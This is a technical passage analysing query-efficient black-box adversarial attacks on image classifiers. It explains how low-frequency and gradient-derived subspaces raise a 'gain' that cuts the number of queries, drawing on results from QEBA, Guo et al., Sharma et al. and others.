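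Let u be the unit gradient at an input drawn from the data, and let C = E[u uᵀ]. The eigenvalues of this d by d matrix sum to 1, and each one is the average share of the gradient's squared length that lies along its eigenvector. If all gradients are parallel, one eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are 0. If gradients point in all directions equally often, every eigenvalue is 1/d.

A random subspace has an expected squared alignment of m/d with any fixed vector, so the expected average over the dataset's gradients is also m/d, whatever the eigenvalues are. This holds even if every gradient lies along the same line.

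When gradients share directions, the result depends more on which random subspace is drawn. If the gradients are spread evenly over k perpendicular directions, their average squared alignment with a random m-dimensional subspace has a standard deviation of about √(2/(km)) times its mean. For m = 10, that is 45% of the mean when all the gradients are parallel (k = 1) and 14% when k = 10.

### The gain of a chosen subspace

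The gain of a subspace is its squared alignment with the gradient, divided by the value expected of a random subspace with the same dimension:

**G = a² / (m/d)**.

A random subspace has an expected gain of 1. The largest possible gain is d/m, for a subspace that contains the whole gradient.

Suppose the attacker draws n random directions inside S, with n no larger than m. They capture on average a share n/m of the squared gradient that S holds, so the squared cosine is a²n/m, or Gn/d. Setting this equal to 1/c² gives

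n ≈ d/(Gc²).

The attacker therefore needs fewer directions, by a factor equal to the gain. Suppose d = 150,528 and a 1,000-dimensional subspace holds 20% of the squared gradient. A random subspace of the same size would hold 0.66%, so the gain is about 30. With c = 10, the attacker needs about 50 directions instead of 1,505.

This choice of subspace also allows a shorter perturbation. The minimum length is 1/√0.2, or about 2.2, times ‖r*‖. In a random subspace of 1,000 dimensions the minimum is 12.3‖r*‖, so an attacker usually could not meet a budget of c = 10.

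The saving is smaller for an attack with a fixed step size. Each step makes √G times as much progress, so the number of steps falls only by a factor of √G, though the final perturbation is also shorter. Rounding or noise in the scores also does less harm because the slopes are steeper than in random directions, by a factor of about 5.5 in the example.

### Low-frequency perturbations

The most common choice for images is a subspace of smooth patterns. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) writes an image as a weighted sum of cosine waves, from slow changes across the whole image to fine checkerboards. The DCT is a rotation, so it preserves Euclidean length. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) keeps only the waves with the lowest frequencies. For a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, keeping one eighth of the frequencies in each direction leaves a subspace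 of 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352 dimensions, or 1/64 of the total.

They ran an attack with full gradient access on ResNet-50 in the whole space and in three of these subspaces. The table shows the perturbation lengths relative to the unrestricted attack, calculated from their mean squared errors, and the square-root law's prediction for a random subspace.

| Dimensions | Relative length | Random subspace, √(d/m) | Success rate |
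|---|---|---|---|
| 150,528 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2,352 | 1.6 | 8 | 100% |
| 588 | 2.4 | 16 | 95.5% |
| 147 | 2.4 | 32 | 56% |

If the boundary is flat, a relative length of 1.6 with 2,352 dimensions means that the subspace holds about 40% of the squared gradient, a gain of 26. The two smaller subspaces don't allow a reliable estimate. The 147-dimensional subspace lies within the 588-dimensional one, so its perturbations could not be shorter for the same images, yet their average length was slightly lower, probably because the averages leave out the failures.

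The ratio of 26 is rough. The unrestricted perturbations had a root mean square length of 2.05, while HopSkipJump later found perturbations with a median length of 0.84 on the same type of network, without using the network's scores. The original attack's perturbations were therefore probably much longer than necessary, and the ratio is accurate only if they exceeded the minimum length by the same factor in both spaces.

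A test with random noise avoids this problem. A random vector inside S typically changes the score by √G times as much as an equally long random vector from the whole space. Guo and colleagues added noise of various lengths to 1,000 images. The success rate was lowest for noise from the whole space and highest for noise limited to about one eighth of the frequencies. This supports a gain above 1 for every low-frequency subspace they tried.

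They then restricted two existing query attacks. For natural evolution strategies with a chosen wrong label as the target, the median number of queries fell from 22,389 to 12,444, a factor of 1.8. The restricted attack kept half of the frequencies in each direction, or a quarter of the dimensions, so its gain G could not exceed 4. If the number of queries falls by a factor of √G, as it does for fixed steps on a flat boundary, G was about 3.2.

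For the boundary attack, a label-only random walk by Brendel and colleagues, the median number of queries fell from 4,020 to 1,128. A factor of two in this reduction came from using one query per iteration instead of two. The number of iterations fell by a factor of only about 1.8.

### Distances to the boundary in each frequency band

In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) measured how the distance to the boundary varies with frequency. They took small groups of neighbouring DCT waves, from the lowest frequencies to the highest, and estimated ‖r*(S)‖ for the span S of each group, using a version of DeepFool restricted to S.

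For LeNet on MNIST and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the distance was small at low frequencies and large at high ones. For DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10, it varied much less across frequencies. Replacing the DCT with a random set of perpendicular directions removed the differences between groups, as theory predicts, because every random group captures about the same small share of the gradient.

Training new networks on images with the low and high frequencies swapped tests whether the pattern comes from the network or from the data. On MNIST and ImageNet, the distances to the decision boundary largely reversed, and the boundary was now close at high frequencies. Smooth patterns therefore work well against ordinary image classifiers mainly because these classifiers learned to use low-frequency features of their training images.

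A second experiment removed the high frequencies from CIFAR-10 images. A network trained on the filtered images had a decision boundary much farther away in high-frequency directions. Training an ordinary network for only a few more rounds on filtered images had the same effect.

### Does a smaller search space help by itself?

Liu and colleagues found that qFool improved when they confined its test steps to the 75 by 75 lowest frequencies. They attributed this to the smaller number of dimensions. In a small subspace, a given number of test steps covers the directions more evenly, so the components unrelated to the gradient cancel better.

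That explanation is incomplete because it applies equally to a random subspace, where better cancellation exactly offsets the loss of most of the gradient. In the notation above, the squared cosine is a²n/m, so reducing m helps only if a² shrinks more slowly than m.

The experiments compared the low-frequency version with the whole input space, not with a random subspace. If the boundary is flat, directions from the whole space do at least as well on average as directions from a random subspace, so a chosen subspace that beats the whole space should also beat a random subspace of equal dimension.

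The table gives the median squared change per pixel value after about 10,000 queries. The last column gives the estimated gain for a flat boundary, assuming that each colour channel has its own pattern (m = 16,875) and that all queries are used for one estimate of the direction.

| Network | Whole space | Low frequencies | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 0.0000116 | 0.0000062 | 2.5 |
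| ResNet-50 | 0.000103 | 0.000041 | 3.3 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.000248 | 0.000180 | 1.9 |

The estimate is more trustworthy for VGG-19 than for ResNet-50. The whole-space perturbations were about 1.3 times as long as the flat-boundary formula predicts from DeepFool's distances on VGG-19, and about five times as long on ResNet-50.

### QEBA's theorem and experiments

*QEBA* modifies HopSkipJump by drawing the test steps from a chosen subspace. Its theorem for sign-based estimates includes the alignment a. With B perpendicular test steps in an m-dimensional subspace, the expected cosine on a flat boundary is about 0.8a√(B/m), which equals 0.8√(GB/d). The gain G therefore helps label-only attacks in the same way as it helps score-based attacks.

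In the experiments, a subspace with one sixteenth of the dimensions reached an alignment of 0.5, a gain of 4. With this gain, the formula gives a cosine of 0.04 for 100 test steps, compared with 0.02 in the whole space. The paper reports about 0.06 for the subspace, which is above its own upper bound.

The lower bound for curved boundaries also needs a correction. As printed, the permitted length of a test step depends on the length of the whole gradient, but only the gradient's projection onto S affects the score inside S. The term w should therefore be Lδ/(2a‖g‖) instead of Lδ/(2‖g‖).

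Without this change, the theorem would allow longer test steps in a random subspace than in the whole space, even though a random direction from a random subspace is also a random direction in the whole space. After the change, a gain of G multiplies the permitted length by √G, so a gain of 4 doubles it.

The attack used three subspaces of 9,408 dimensions. Two consisted of smooth patterns, one from the DCT and one from enlarging small images. For the third, principal component analysis found the directions that account for most of the variation in the gradients of five other networks. On 50 pairs of ImageNet images, the goal was to make a ResNet-18 give a chosen wrong label with a mean squared error of at most 0.001.

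| Queries | Whole space | Enlarged small images | Low frequencies | Components of other networks' gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 16% | 40% | 42% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 74% | 76% | 74% |
| 20,000 | 84% | 98% | 96% | 98% |

With 50 pairs, the differences between the three chosen subspaces are too small to rank them, but all three clearly beat the whole space at 5,000 and 10,000 queries. Surprisingly, the gradients of other networks gave no advantage over generic smooth patterns. *QEBA* suggests that the sample of gradients was too small to find the best components in 150,528 dimensions.

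### A comparison at equal dimension

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested whether low frequencies matter or whether any smaller search space would suffice. They compared four subspaces with the same number of DCT waves, using low, middle, high or random frequencies. The images measured 299 by 299 pixels, and the smallest subspace kept 32 by 32 waves per colour channel.

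Low frequencies gave the highest success rate of the four in every reported setting. The attacks limited the largest change to any pixel value. They had access to the gradients of the target or a substitute network, so the results don't measure query savings.

The random selection also differs from a uniformly random subspace because it picks whole rows and columns of frequencies. Its expected gain is 1, but the gain varies more from draw to draw when the gradient is concentrated in a few waves. Averaging over three draws only partly reduces this variation.

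Against an undefended network, the low-frequency attack did worse than an unrestricted one. This is consistent with a gain above 1, because an attacker who can compute the gradient doesn't benefit from searching fewer directions and loses the part of the gradient outside the subspace. The gain matters to attackers who have to find the gradient through queries.

Low-frequency attacks sometimes beat unrestricted ones against adversarially trained ImageNet networks, even with full gradient access, and especially when the attack had only one step. Sharma and colleagues concluded that adversarial training had protected these networks mainly at higher frequencies. Consistent with this, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that adversarial training of a ResNet-50 increased the distance to the decision boundary most at high frequencies. The gain of low-frequency subspaces may therefore be higher on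 adversarially trained networks than on ordinary ones.

### Subspaces built from the gradients themselves

An attacker who knows the matrix C can choose the subspace spanned by the m eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. This subspace has the highest possible average squared alignment, which equals the sum s of those eigenvalues, and its average gain is sd/m. If all the eigenvalues are equal, s = m/d and no subspace does better than a random one on average.

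Theorem 1 of Dohmatob and colleagues turns this average into a statement about individual inputs. For any α below √s, the alignment is at least α for a share of inputs no smaller than

(s − α²) / (1 − α²).

The proof uses only the fact that a squared alignment never exceeds 1. If p is the share of inputs with alignment at least α, the average squared alignment s is at most p + (1 − p)α², and solving for p gives the result.

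The guarantee is weak when s is small. With s = 0.2 and m = 1,000, as in the worked example, it guarantees a higher squared alignment than a random subspace's average for only about 19% of inputs. In the worst case, a fifth of the gradients lie entirely in the subspace and the rest are orthogonal to it. The average gain is still 30, but the attack fails on four images out of five. A random subspace of 1,000 dimensions has a much lower average alignment but is about equally useful for nearly every image.

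Dohmatob and colleagues use the covariance matrix of the gradients in place of C, which means subtracting the mean gradient first. The theorem remains true, but the subtraction can remove the most useful direction. In a linear classifier every gradient is the same, so the covariance matrix is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee, even though the attacker needs only one direction.

They tested the idea with m = 1 on the same three small two-class networks they had used for random subspaces. They computed the top eigenvector from 1,000 gradients and added it as the same perturbation to every input in a separate test set. In each network, the largest eigenvalue was much larger than the others, and the fooling rate rose rapidly as the allowed perturbation size increased. In 784 dimensions, a perturbation in a random direction would typically have to be tens of times longer than the margin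 to fool the network. However, gradients are more likely to align in small two-class networks like these than in a network with 1,000 classes.

### Choices that are worse than random

A subspace with a gain below 1 requires more directions than a random one. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues created an extreme case with artificial data in 100 dimensions, where only one direction, u₁, carried information about the label and the other 99 contained noise. They trained a network with ten hidden layers on it and measured the median distance to the boundary in several subspaces. The table lists these distances, with the gain on a flat boundary added.

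| Subspace | Dimensions | Median distance | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The line along u₁ | 1 | 2.5 | 100 |
| One random subspace | 3 | 27.9 | 0.27 |
| A random subspace at right angles to u₁ | 3 | 102 | 0.02 |
| Everything at right angles to u₁ | 99 | 12.4 | 0.04 |

The three-dimensional subspace orthogonal to u₁ needed perturbations nearly four times as long as the random one did. Only about 15% of random draws align as poorly as this one, and the square-root law predicts a shorter distance of about 14. Searching all 99 uninformative dimensions was hardly better than searching a typical random subspace of three dimensions.

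The high frequencies are a similar case for ordinary ImageNet networks. The experiment with swapped frequencies shows that a good choice for one network can be bad for another. Low frequencies also matter less on CIFAR-10, where the boundary is about equally close in every band. When Sharma and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, restricting the perturbation to a quarter of the frequencies in each direction cut the attack's success rate from 54.6% to 37.0%.

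Preprocessing can also change which subspace works best. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, the ordinary boundary attack made no progress against a network that first compressed its input as a JPEG, while the low-frequency version succeeded. JPEG compression discards much of the fine detail, so most high-frequency test steps do not change what the network receives.

An attacker who is unsure about a subspace can draw half of the directions from it and half from the whole input space. On a flat boundary, the two halves' contributions to the squared cosine add, so the attacker needs about 2d/((G + 1)c²) directions, provided the subspace has enough dimensions to supply its half. In the worked example this is 97 directions, compared with 50 if all of them come from the subspace. If the subspace contains none of the gradient, the attacker uses all 1,000 of its dimensions without benefit and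 needs about 2,500 directions in total, compared with 1,505 for a purely random search.
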